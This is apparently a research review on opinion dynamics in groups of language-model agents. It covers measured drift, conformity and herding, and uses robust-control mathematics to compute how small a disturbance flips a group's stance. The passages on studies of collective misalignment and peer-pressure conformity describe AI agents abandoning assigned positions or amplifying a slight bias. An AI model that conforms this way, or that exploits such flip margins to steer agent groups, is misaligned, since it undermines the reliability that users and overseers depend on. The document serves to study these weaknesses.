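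The control runs suggest that the same language model can drift by itself or move mainly under peer pressure, depending on how firmly one sentence in the prompt states its position. With mildly worded personas, the standard deviation of opinions among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14 when they only answered the survey repeatedly, and to 0.16 when they also discussed the issue. Discussion had almost no net effect on the spread, even though a model of social influence fit the opinions best. With strongly committed personas, every Opus agent stayed on its assigned side when it had no peers, but only 60% did so after a discussion.

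Prompts may also explain the small drift that Nasim and Fay measured, because theirs repeated each agent's original statement every round, with a stated weight of 0.3. Without an assigned attitude, their language model rated the MMR claim at −0.99 and the child-mortality claim at +0.89. If the groups started near zero, they moved only about a sixth of the way to these positions in 33 rounds, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.83. So starting opinions can have a lasting effect in groups that exchange text.

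The form of the exchange could still matter. An agent that sees only numbers can average them without thinking about the topic, whereas writing an argument draws on what the model knows and believes. Choosing between two fixed answers may differ from both. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) started groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents from seven divisions of opinion on whether gender should follow self-identification or biological sex. Groups that favoured one answer when they started evenly split adopted the other when a large enough majority started with it, though not in every case the team tried. No starting majority could have had that lasting effect if the pull were constant and the agents had almost no attachment to their first opinions, as in the fits for the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

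No experiment has varied the language model and the form of exchange separately while measuring the slope. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to test because its weights are public and Yang has already measured how strongly single copies respond to a neighbour. If Llama groups discussing gun control had a slope near 1 when they exchanged numbers and near 0 when they exchanged posts, the form of exchange would explain most of the conflict. A slope near 0 in both conditions would suggest that the difference comes from the language model.

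## Is a single agent's update an average at all?

Fitting a model to a whole discussion means inferring the update rule from agents that all influence one another at once. A more direct method is to give one agent an opinion, show it a peer's opinion and record its next answer. When Dhayalkar did this with eight small open models, many of the new answers were not averages of the two opinions. Yang tested newer models, which moved part of the way toward a single peer's opinion, much as averaging predicts, but their response to one peer didn't predict their response to several.

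### Measuring one update

Dhayalkar gives each model a short chat in which it appears to have already stated its confidence in a claim, for example 35%. The next message reports that another participant's estimate is 80% and asks for an updated figure. If x is the planted opinion and x′ the new one, the realised weight on the peer is

(x′ − x) / (peer's opinion − x)

| Realised weight | New opinion, if x = 0.35 and the peer is at 0.80 | What the agent did |
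|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.26 | Moved away from the peer |
| 0 | 0.35 | Ignored the peer |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | Moved part of the way |
| 1 | 0.80 | Adopted the peer's opinion |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | Went past the peer |

DeGroot averaging allows only weights from 0 to 1. So does Friedkin-Johnsen averaging in this test, because the planted opinion is also the agent's first opinion.

Planting an opinion is not very artificial, because an agent's earlier opinions usually reach it only through the prompt. Liu (2026) found in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* that GPT-4o agents stayed closer to a blend of their own and their peers' answers while the prompt showed that blend, but the effect disappeared as soon as the blend was left out. Under DeGroot averaging, past influence would have persisted in each agent's last opinion.

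The test used seven planted opinions and seven peer opinions, all between 0.05 and 0.95. It covered 15 true claims, 15 common myths and 15 unsettled questions, with four wordings of the peer's message. Each model therefore had 8,820 exchanges, plus 315 control runs without a peer, for a total of 73,080 runs across all models. Dhayalkar calculated realised weights only when the two opinions were at least 0.30 apart, because dividing by a small gap makes the result unstable.

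In the next table, the "range" runs from the agent's opinion to the peer's. The third column counts only updates that leave this range in the direction opposite to the model's drift in the control runs. The last two columns give the average change in a pair's mean opinion when each agent reads the other. This change would be zero if both agents gave each other the same weight.

| Model | Left the range | Left it against the drift | Moved away from the peer | Change in mean, true claims | Change in mean, false claims |
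|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

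Dhayalkar describes the moves away from a peer as active repulsion, which no table of non-negative weights can reproduce. But an agent can have a negative realised weight without being repelled. Suppose an agent has an own-view pull of p = 0.2 toward b = 0.95, and gives the other 0.8 to an average that is three quarters its current opinion and one quarter the peer's. Starting from 0.5, it moves to 0.65 if the peer is at 0.8, and to 0.53 if the peer is at 0.2. The second move has a realised weight of −0.1, even though the peer's low opinion made the agent's rise smaller.

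Drift probably accounts for many of the measured moves away too. Each move away also leaves the range, so the stricter count puts an upper limit on how many went against the drift. That limit is about a third of the moves away for Gemma-2 and just under half for Llama. For most of the other models, the counts give no useful limit.

An own-view pull can't explain the stricter exits, in which an agent leaves the range against its drift, because it moves the agent the same way whether or not a peer is present. These exits are therefore evidence against every linear model considered so far. They make up 38% of updates for the smallest language model but at most 13% for the other seven. These percentages are uncertain, because the word "reconsider" in the control prompt may have changed the drift.

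A realised weight between 0 and 1 doesn't prove averaging either. The recorded opinion is an expected value, so a model that repeats "35" 60% of the time and copies "80" 40% of the time scores 0.53, the same as a model that always answers "53". *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) counts copied answers separately for this reason. Its averaging rule fits only weakly in the "minimal-effort" condition.

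### How a small drift adds up

A steady drift adds up over many rounds, like the small reading and writing errors that Akbar and colleagues measured. At 0.02 per round, a group that starts at 0.3 crosses 0.5 after ten rounds, and a group that starts lower still crosses it, but later.

The two smallest Qwen models drift upward about equally on true and false claims, so they seem to agree with whatever they read rather than weigh evidence. Llama drifts up on true claims and down on false ones, as it would if it were pulled toward its own knowledge.

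The average drift can still have the wrong sign for a particular group. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-3 drift slightly downward on false claims, but real groups of 12 agents ended with average confidence of 0.73 and 0.79 in the false claims they discussed. Llama groups ended at 0.14, Gemma-2 groups at 0.35 and Mistral groups at 0.47. The groups discussed only two of the 15 false claims, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that humans use 10% of their brains. Drift also depends on the agents' current opinions, so an average over the whole grid may not apply to a given group.

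### Twelve real agents and 10,000 simulated ones

The real groups used four kinds of network, with 80 groups per model. Changing the network moved the final opinion on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

In the groups of 10,000, a program replaced the language models. It took each agent's next opinion from the table of updates measured for its model, interpolating between grid points. On the real groups, this fitted rule predicted the next round better than DeGroot averaging, whose error was 1.3 to 4.1 times as large. In the large simulations, each agent read one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds, on 27 networks with algebraic connectivity from 0 to 5.49. Connectivity and the average number of neighbours explained no variation in the final mean beyond what other factors explained. The starting mean and the share of committed agents explained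 up to 23%, depending on the model.

This is weaker evidence against averaging than the paper's title, *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, suggests. Under DeGroot averaging, a large group whose initial opinions are scattered at random over the network usually ends near its starting mean, however well connected it is. Connectivity would therefore have had almost no effect on where simulated DeGroot agents ended up either. Extra links also help much less when each agent reads only one neighbour per round.

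The starting mean is the better test, because DeGroot averaging predicts that raising it raises the final mean by the same amount. Yang uses the slope of the final mean on the starting mean to detect an own-view pull. This slope was close to zero for Llama and the two smallest Qwen models, and between 0.17 and 0.49 for four others. Only Qwen2.5 3B stayed close to the DeGroot prediction, which Dhayalkar attributes to a drift too small to reach the end of the scale in 30 rounds.

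### One peer and several peers

Yang avoids the drift problem by varying the peer's opinion and measuring the slope of the agent's answer against it, called the coupling gain. The gain is 0 if the agent ignores the peer and 1 if its answer rises by as much as the peer's opinion. Any drift that doesn't depend on the peer doesn't affect the slope. In the own-view example above, raising the peer's opinion from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the agent's answer by 0.12, so the gain is 0.2.

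| Model | Gain from one peer's number | Pull from a group arguing in text | Final range of opinions in six-agent discussions (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The one-peer gains barely changed when Yang reworded the prompt. But a number not attributed to anyone moved DeepSeek and Claude about as much as a peer's opinion did, so the gains don't measure anything especially social.

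When opinions are numbers, several peers together influence an agent about as much as averaging predicts. If Claude gives each peer the same weight relative to its own opinion, a gain of 0.15 from one peer implies a gain of 0.47 from five, and Yang measured 0.42. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 0.52, and the measured gain was 0.67.

When agents exchange written arguments, the one-peer gain predicts the reverse of how closely groups agree. DeepSeek responds most to one peer's number, yet the agents in its groups stayed far apart, while groups of the two models with the lowest gains nearly reached agreement. The pull from a group arguing in text was a much better predictor, with a correlation of −0.70 with the final range across 16 models (p = 0.008).

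Yang argues that this counts against every additive rule, meaning any rule of the form

x′ = G(x, S), with S = w₁k(x₁) + w₂k(x₂) + …

Here k turns each peer's opinion into a contribution that never falls as the opinion rises, the weights w are nonnegative, and the new opinion x′ rises with the total S. DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen averaging both have this form. Five peers with the same opinion push the agent at least as far as one of them would if the rule adds their contributions, and exactly as far if it averages them. Under either rule, an agent that responds to one peer must therefore also respond to five who share that opinion.

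DeepSeek seems to break this rule. One peer's written argument gives a gain of 0.27, but a group's written arguments give a pull of 0.01 or less. This is good evidence against additivity if the two tests were otherwise alike. Yang suggests that agents may respond to whether the group agrees, rather than to each member separately.

The comparison across models is weaker. Over 15 models, the one-peer gain and the group pull had a rank correlation of −0.48. Shuffling the scores would produce a correlation this strong about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), and Yang calls the result suggestive. The two tests also used different formats, numbers for one peer and text for the group. Switching to text raises GPT-5.5's one-peer gain to 0.35, above DeepSeek's 0.27, so some of the reversal may come from the format rather than from how agents combine peers.

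The proof also covers less than Yang claims, because it rules out a negative correlation across models only if responses don't level off. For example, one peer might move model A by 0.40 and five peers might move it by 0.42, while one peer moves model B by 0.15 and five move it by 0.60. Both models could be additive, yet A moves more than B with one peer and less with five.

The number of peers also has an irregular effect in other experiments. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ten peers often had no more influence than five, and in many cases less. Models conformed readily when the peers' answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far away, whereas fixed weights imply that a more distant opinion causes a larger shift. However, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work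 by Zhu and colleagues in which conformity did rise with the number of unanimous peers. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied the authority behind a stated norm. Eight models conformed 80% to 88% of the time, whether a few people had mentioned the norm casually or an executive had ordered it.

### Do agents move away from their peers?

Yang also put agents with strong opinions opposite a hostile neighbour. All five newer models moved toward the neighbour or stayed put, while Dhayalkar found that 5% to 24% of updates moved away. The studies differ in the size and age of their models, and also in what they measure. Both studies tested Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their coupling gains were between 0.25 and 0.34, although 14% and 22% of their individual updates moved away from the peer. Both results can be right, because a model can respond positively to its peer while drifting the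 other way.

The finding that agents don't move away may not extend to groups. In Yang's group test, Llama 3.1 70B had a pull of −0.10, so on average it moved slightly away from the group.

### Thresholds

Many groups exchange choices rather than numbers, and an agent's response to its peers is then often S-shaped. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, yes-or-no questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI. Each prompt stated the model's previous answer and the percentage of its ten peers who disagreed. A few dissenters had little effect. Around a threshold, each additional dissenter made the model much more likely to switch, and beyond that threshold more dissenters made little difference.

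The threshold depended on the question and on the starting answer. On a green-energy question about the model's feelings, half of the "yes" answers switched at 63% disagreement, but half of the "no" answers switched only at 93%. For questions about values, the thresholds were 85% for an initial "yes" and 63% for an initial "no". GPT-4o-mini typically switched at 40% to 50%.

The answer format may produce part of this shape. An agent could average the answers, giving its own a weight of 0.4 and its peers' a combined weight of 0.6, then round the result to "yes" or "no". Its stated answer would flip abruptly when about 83% of its peers disagreed with it. Because peers receive only the rounded answer, the group has a threshold even if each agent is averaging.

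Thresholds can also make the network matter in ways that averaging doesn't predict. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran groups of 100 agents on a question where agents switched from "yes" at 55% disagreement but from "no" only at 95%. Groups that started 80% "no" agreed in about four or five rounds on all ten networks. Of the groups that started 80% "yes", those on a lattice, where agents read only nearby agents, always agreed, while fully connected groups never did. The thresholds may explain this difference. In a fully connected group, every "no" agent sees about 80% disagreement, which is too little to make it switch. On a lattice, a few "no" agents have almost only "yes" neighbours, so they switch, which leaves other "no" agents with less support.

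### Two stable outcomes

A simple rule shows what a threshold at 0.5 does to a group. If m is the share of agents in favour, let the next round's share be

m³ / (m³ + (1 − m)³)

| Round | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The rule cubes the odds m/(1 − m) every round, so it roughly triples a small lead. In a group of 100, two agents switching sides can change the initial m from 0.49 to 0.51 and reverse the outcome. Under DeGroot averaging with equal influence, the same two agents would move the final opinion by only 0.02.

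De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured a curve of this kind for ten models that are now old. Agents chose between two options with nothing to recommend either, after seeing everyone else's current choice. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

½ [1 + tanh(β(2m − 1))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The majority force β is the factor by which one round of updates multiplies a small lead. If β is below 1, leads fade and the group hovers around an even split. If it is above 1, each option has its own stable majority. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

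For most models, β fell as groups grew. Agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces this to weak majorities, which agents followed less reliably in larger groups. They followed a 75-to-25 majority reliably at every group size.

Some groups have only one stable outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied agents that must settle on one of two words. For most combinations of model and word pair, either unanimous agreement was stable on both words, or it was stable only on the stronger word.

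In Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, the rule includes such a lean, h. If y is the group's average choice on a scale from −1 to 1, then

y(t+1) = tanh[(J y(t) + h) / T]

where J is the strength of conformity and T is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's answers are. When J/T is above 1, even a tiny lean decides the outcome for a group that starts evenly split. Lower temperatures should therefore make groups more likely to turn a slight bias into a shared one. Okawa tested this with ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choosing stock portfolios. At low temperatures, an initial lean toward US stocks became the group's position within one or two rounds, and higher temperatures made groups more resistant. Near the transition, a temperature change of about 0.1 was enough to make a difference. The transition is gradual in small groups, and mixing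 different kinds of agents makes it more gradual still.

### Near and far from the tipping point

Control engineers have a more general model of such groups. Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2022), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics With Tunable Sensitivity*, start from averaging but let the effect of other agents' opinions level off. With opinions centred on zero, agent i's opinion changes at the rate

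−d y_i + u S(α y_i + γ × the sum of its neighbours' opinions) + input_i

Here d is resistance to forming an opinion, u is attention to others, S is a function that levels off, such as tanh, and α and γ are the strengths of an agent's own opinion and of each neighbour's. The input is a constant outside push. The tipping point is at

u* = d / (α + γλ)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. It is N − 1 if all N agents read one another and 2 on a ring. Without inputs, a group below u* settles at neutral, while a group above it settles on one side or the other.

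For five agents that all read one another, with d = 1, α = 1, γ = 0.25 and S = tanh, the tipping point is u* = 0.5. If every agent starts neutral and receives an input of 0.01, the group settles as follows.

| Attention u | Final opinion |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.97 |

Just below the tipping point, the group amplifies the input by a factor of 17. At u = 1, the group is very easy to flip before it has formed an opinion. An input of 0.01 in the other direction would have sent it to −0.97 instead of 0.97. Once the group has settled at 0.97, flipping it is much harder and takes an opposing input of about 0.27.

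Bizyaeva and colleagues use this contrast in their designs by letting attention rise as opinions strengthen, so a group can respond to a weak signal and then hold its decision. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) draws on the same mechanism for teams of robots. If γ stays the same, u* falls as a fully connected group grows. *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* (2026) scales γ down as the number of agents grows, which can keep the tipping point from vanishing in large networks.

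The majority-force rule is a special case of this model. When agents update one at a time, the group's average choice follows the same equation with d = u = 1 and α + γλ = β. The example at u = 1 therefore also describes a large group with a majority force of 2. If the language model were biased on a topic, that bias would act as a constant input to the group. Above a strength of about 0.27, only the outcome matching the bias would remain stable, so the group would end up there whatever its starting majority.

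## In the averaging models, how small a change flips the group's stance?

The three agents in a line from the DeGroot example start at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 and agree on 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the group is in favour by 0.05. Its flip margin is the size of the smallest change that brings the final opinion down to 0.5, since anything slightly larger reverses the stance. The margin depends on the kind of change. A one-off change to an agent's opinion has to be fairly large, such as 0.1 for the middle agent, but a pull toward the other side that acts in every round can flip the group however weak it is.

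### Distance to instability

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that mainly studies how much error in its model a system can tolerate before it becomes unstable, meaning that disturbances no longer die out. For a linear rule x(t+1) = A x(t), disturbances die out if every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in absolute value. The stability margin is the size of the smallest change to A that makes the system unstable.

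Hinrichsen and Pritchard made this idea precise with the stability radius, which they introduced in *Stability radii of linear systems* (1986). In *Robustness Measures for Linear Systems with Application to Stability Radii* (1992), they considered changes of the form

A → A + B D C

Here D is the unknown change, and the fixed matrices B and C determine which entries of A it can alter. For example, if B is a column with 1 in second place and zeros elsewhere, only agent 2's row can change. The stability radius is the size of the smallest D that makes the system unstable. Size usually means D's largest singular value, which is the most that D can stretch a list of numbers.

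The small-gain theorem gives a quick guarantee of stability. It treats the known system and the unknown change as a loop, each feeding its output to the other. If the system amplifies signals by at most g and the change amplifies them by less than 1/g, the signal shrinks on every trip around the loop and dies out. With the rule x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t), a constant push builds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times its size, so g = 5 and any change below 0.2 leaves the system stable. This limit is exact here, because adding 0.2 raises the coefficient to 1, and x then no longer decays.

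For networks, the theorem often gives only a lower bound on the margin. In *Exact Robust Instability Analysis for Networked Dynamical Systems with Biological Application*, Hara, Hori and colleagues (2026) use it to get a lower bound for the opposite problem, finding the smallest independent changes to the agents that *stabilise* an unstable network. They point out that the true minimum is generally larger than the bound.

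One reason for the gap is that the theorem ignores structure. An agent can't give weight to a message it never receives, but the guarantee also covers changes in which it does. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced the structured singular value, written μ, to avoid this excess caution. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it for a matrix M and a set of allowed changes:

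1/μ(M) = the size of the smallest allowed D for which I − MD is singular

A matrix is singular if it turns some nonzero list of numbers into all zeros. In the loop, this means a signal can persist without any input. If no allowed change makes the matrix singular, μ is zero, and the margin shrinks as μ grows.

### A stable group can flip

The stability radius is not very informative for DeGroot groups. The largest eigenvalue of W is exactly 1, so the group is already on the edge of instability, and multiplying every weight by 1.01 would make opinions grow without limit. The margin is therefore zero if any change to the weights is allowed. It is infinite if the weights must stay non-negative and each row must still sum to one, because opinions then never leave their starting range.

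Changing the links in a DeGroot group can change what the group agrees on, or it can stop the group from agreeing at all. The next table compares the smallest link changes that have each effect in the three-agent example.

| Event | Smallest change to the links |
|---|---|
| The group no longer agrees | 0.75 of weight in total, moved by two agents |
| The agreed opinion moves | any amount, for most links |
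| The stance flips | 1/12 of agent 2's weight |

To prevent agreement, agents 1 and 2 would have to ignore each other's opinions. Agent 1 would take back the 0.5 weight it gives agent 2, and agent 2 would take back the 0.25 it gives agent 1. Together, these changes move nine times as much weight as a flip requires.

To flip the group's stance, agent 2 moves 1/12 of its weight from agent 1 to agent 3. Its row becomes (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), and the network weights π take the same values. The group then settles at 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.5. The eigenvalues of W remain 1, 0.5 and 0, so disagreement still halves in each later round. A test of stability, or of how fast the group agrees, would not detect the change.

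### One-off changes and altered links

With network weights π = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), lowering one agent's opinion lowers the final opinion by that amount times the agent's weight. The following changes are just enough to reach the threshold.

| Opinion lowered once | By how much |
|---|---|
| Agent 2 | 0.1 |
| Agent 1 or agent 3 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.05 |

The timing of the change doesn't matter, because DeGroot averaging conserves the weighted mean. Lowering agent 2's opinion by 0.1 in round 20, when all three agents are at 0.55, has the same effect as lowering it at the start.

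Timing does matter for links. If agent i moves an amount ε of its weight from agent j to agent k, the final opinion changes by

π′_i × ε × the sum over all rounds of [x_k(t) − x_j(t)]

where π′_i is agent i's network weight after the change, and the opinions are those of the undisturbed discussion. (The formula follows from multiplying the undisturbed rule by π′ and adding up the rounds.) Agent 3's opinion is below agent 1's by 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.15 and so on, a total of 1.2. The final opinion therefore falls by 0.5 × 1.2 × ε = 0.6ε, which is 0.05 when ε = 1/12.

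Changing a link thus affects the group's stance only while the agents disagree, and the effect shrinks as they converge. If agent 2 changes its weights after round 1, it has to move 1/6 of its weight away from agent 1 to flip the group, instead of 1/12. After round 2 it would have to move 1/3, which is more than it gives agent 1, so this change can no longer flip the group.

The size of the change needed also depends on which agent changes its weights. To flip the stance, agent 3 would have to move 1/4 of its weight from agent 2 to itself, and agent 1 would have to move 1/2 from itself to agent 2. In every case, at least 1/12 of the total influence has to move between agents, because moving a share q changes the final opinion by at most q times the range of first opinions. Here the final opinion is 0.05 from the threshold and the range is 0.6, so q must be at least 0.05/0.6 = 1/12.

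### Changes that last

Now suppose that every agent feels a constant pull of weight p toward 0.4, so the rule becomes x(t+1) = (1 − p) W x(t) + 0.4p. The group's weighted mean after t rounds is

m(t) = 0.4 + 0.15 (1 − p)^t

This drops below 0.5 once (1 − p)^t is less than 2/3.

| Weight of the pull, p | Rounds until the group flips |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 406 |
| 0.01 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 4 |

With unlimited rounds, the flip margin for such a pull is zero, but a deadline makes it positive. The smallest p that flips the group is about 0.04 if the discussion stops after 10 rounds and about 0.005 if it stops after 80.

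A single committed agent, one that never changes its opinion, also eventually brings the whole group to its opinion. If agent 3 repeats 0.3 in every round, the average opinion falls below 0.5 in round 2, and everyone ends at 0.3. Agent 3 still flips the group if it keeps only slightly more than three quarters of its weight on its own opinion.

Small lasting changes have large effects because DeGroot averaging reduces only the disagreement between agents. If all the agents move down by 0.05 together, their averages also move down by 0.05, and nothing moves them back up. Each new push therefore adds in full to the earlier ones.

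### What attachment to first opinions changes

Attachment to first opinions limits how far a repeated error can move the group. With s = 0.8, the agents settle at 0.66, 0.54 and 0.46, an average of 0.553. If something lowers every agent's opinion by d in each round, such as a small, steady error in how agents read messages, the total effect levels off at 5d. The plain average reaches 0.5 when d is 0.0107. The weighted mean, which settles at 0.55 without this error, reaches 0.5 when d is 0.01. As attachment weakens, the shift per round needed to bring the group to 0.5 shrinks quickly.

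| s | Total effect of a push d per round | Flip margin for d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2d | 0.029 |
| 0.8 | 5d | 0.011 |
| 0.95 | 20d | 0.0025 |
| 1 (DeGroot) | no limit | 0 |

A pull toward 0.4 now has a positive margin as well. The weighted mean settles at (0.55a + 0.4p)/(a + p), which equals 0.5 when p is half of a. If the attachment a is 0.2, the pull's weight p must reach 0.1 to flip the example group. The largest attachment that Probine and colleagues fitted to their language-model groups was 0.038, and at that value a pull of 0.019 would be enough.

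Attachment to first opinions makes a one-off disturbance during the discussion lose at least a fifth of its effect on the weighted mean every round. It does not protect the group against changes to the first opinions themselves, because the model uses them again every round. Flipping the group takes a drop of 0.114 in agent 2's first opinion, only slightly more than the 0.1 needed under DeGroot averaging.

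### Finding flips with the structured singular value

Real disturbances may combine, for example when rewording a prompt changes both whom an agent trusts and how it reads. The structured singular value can handle such combinations when s is below 1. The derivation below applies Packard and Doyle's definition of this value to a group's stance, whereas their results concern the stability and performance of control systems.

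Let u be the constant part of the opinion rule, a x(0) + p b. At rest, the opinions satisfy (I − sW) x = u. Let h be the row of weights that forms the group's average, here (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and let θ be the threshold. The average is at the threshold when h x = θ. Both conditions fit into one square matrix, N0:

| | Columns for the agents | Last column |
|---|---|---|
| Rows for the agents | I − sW | −u |
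| Last row | h | −θ |

Multiplying N0 by the list (x, 1) gives zeros exactly when x is a resting point whose average is θ. The determinant of N0, which is zero when the matrix is singular, splits into two factors:

det N0 = det(I − sW) × (m* − θ)

where m* is the average at rest. N0 is therefore singular if the average is at the threshold, or if the group has lost its unique resting point. The second case cannot occur while s is below 1 and W remains a table of averaging weights. Under DeGroot averaging, I − W is always singular, so N0 is singular from the start and the method does not apply.

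A disturbance changes N0 to N0 + B D C. If N0 itself is not singular, then

det(N0 + B D C) = det N0 × det(I − MD), with M = −C N0⁻¹ B

The left side is zero exactly when I − MD is singular. So, by the definition of μ, 1/μ(M) is the size of the smallest allowed D that brings the group to the threshold or destroys its resting point.

To check this on the three agents with s = 0.8, let D be a single number δ, the weight that agent 2 moves from agent 1 to agent 3. Then B is the column (0, 1, 0, 0), C is the row 0.8 × (1, 0, −1, 0), and M is exactly 7, so the flip margin should be 1/7. Solving the opinion equations directly with δ = 1/7 gives 0.614, 0.471 and 0.414, which average 0.5 as expected. Attachment raises the margin for this link from 1/12 to 1/7.

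With a second disturbance that lowers every opinion by 0.1δ₂ in each round, M becomes a two-by-two table with rows (7, 15) and (4.375, 9.375), and D has δ₁ and δ₂ on its diagonal. This gives μ = 16.4 and a margin of 0.061, so the group reaches the threshold if agent 2 moves 0.061 of its weight and every opinion drops by 0.0061 per round. Either change alone would have to be about twice as large. The margin also depends on the choice of units. Here the disturbances are scaled in D so that moving 0.1 of weight is equal in size to a push of 0.01 per round.

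The example also shows how engineers calculate μ. Packard and Doyle prove that μ lies between the largest eigenvalue of M in absolute value, here 16.4, and the largest singular value, here 19.5. The singular value gives the small-gain guarantee that any combination below 1/19.5 = 0.051 is safe. The guarantee is cautious because it also allows for off-diagonal entries in D, which have no meaning here. Packard and Doyle tighten the upper bound by rescaling. Dividing the 15 by 1.85 and multiplying the 4.375 by 1.85 leaves μ unchanged but reduces the largest singular value to 16.4. The two bounds then agree, so μ is 16.4.

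Testing whether a change flips the group's resting point requires only one matrix. *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability* (2015) explains that a full stability test requires μ at infinitely many frequencies, because disturbances can oscillate. However, the flip test assumes that the change stays constant and that agents average with fixed weights. If agents' responses follow an S-shaped curve, as in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's tests, its margin can miss a tipping point.

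### Why exact margins can be hard to compute

Weights and opinions are real numbers, but the standard form of μ also allows complex numbers in D, even though a complex change has no meaning in a discussion. Suppose a flip required 1 + 4δ² = 0. No real δ solves this equation, so no real change of this kind could flip the group, but the complex calculation would report a margin of 0.5 because δ = i/2 is a solution. The calculation can therefore understate the margin, but it can never overstate it, because the complex changes include all the real ones.

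*Subspace Method for the Estimation of Large-Scale Structured Real Stability Radius* (2021) therefore considers it more plausible to allow only real changes to a real system. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, had already considered systems whose parameters are known to be real. But real margins are harder to compute. In the usual setting, the complex stability radius is 1 divided by the system's peak amplification. The first constructive formula for the real stability radius appeared in 1995, according to *Approximating the Real Structured Stability Radius with Frobenius Norm Bounded Perturbations* (2017). Hinrichsen and Pritchard had introduced the idea nine years earlier.

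The problem is even harder when several real changes can be made independently. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026), a survey of methods for finding the nearest matrix with a given property, reports that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a flat family of real matrices contains a singular one. An example of such a family is all matrices N0 + B D C, where the entries of D can be any real numbers. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size.

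The difficulty comes from the number of combinations of weight changes. Suppose k links can each gain or lose up to r of weight, with the agent's other weights making up the difference. The determinant varies linearly with each change when the others are held fixed, so its extreme values occur where every link has changed by the full amount, up or down. There are 2^k such combinations, which is about a million for 20 links and about 10⁴⁵ for 150 links (30 agents that each read five others).

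Despite the general hardness result, the flip margin is practical to compute when each agent can move up to ε of its own weight among the agents it already reads, including itself. The worst case can be found by computing the resting opinions, having every agent move weight from the highest opinion it reads to the lowest, and repeating until nothing changes. Since no weight is negative, lowering one agent's opinion never raises another's, so the worst choice for one agent is also the worst for the group. In the example with s = 0.8, the group flips when each agent moves about 0.094 of its weight, compared with 0.143 when only agent 2 does. This method fails when all the agents share one budget, because one must then also decide which agents to change.

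When engineers can't compute an exact answer, they use bounds. *Structured Input-Output Modeling and Robust Stability Analysis of Compressible Flows* (2024) explains that an upper bound on μ can prove a system safe, while a lower bound can prove that some allowed change makes it unstable. Searching for the smallest harmful change gives only a lower bound on μ, so it can overstate the safety margin. Noferini and Poloni give the example of a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), where only the diagonal entries may change. Changing the first entry from 1 to 0 makes the matrix singular, so the true distance is 1. A standard search that follows the slope of the distance function finds only the change from 2 to 0, which gives a distance of 2.

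### Recent theorems on disturbed networks

Abedinzadeh and Akyol prove that Friedkin-Johnsen groups whose weights vary over time remain stable under small changes. They assume that without the changes, the effect of past opinions shrinks at least as fast as cγ^t after t rounds, with γ below 1. They also assume that all weights stay non-negative and that each agent's weights, including its attachment, still sum to one. The group then remains stable if the absolute changes in each agent's social weights always add up to less than

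−(γ/c) ln γ

For the three agents with s = 0.8, c is 1 and γ is 0.8, so the limit is 0.179. This guarantee does not prevent the stance from flipping. The group reaches the threshold when each agent moves 0.094 of its weight, and the absolute changes to sW then add up to 0.15 per row. Slightly larger changes flip the stance while staying within the limit.

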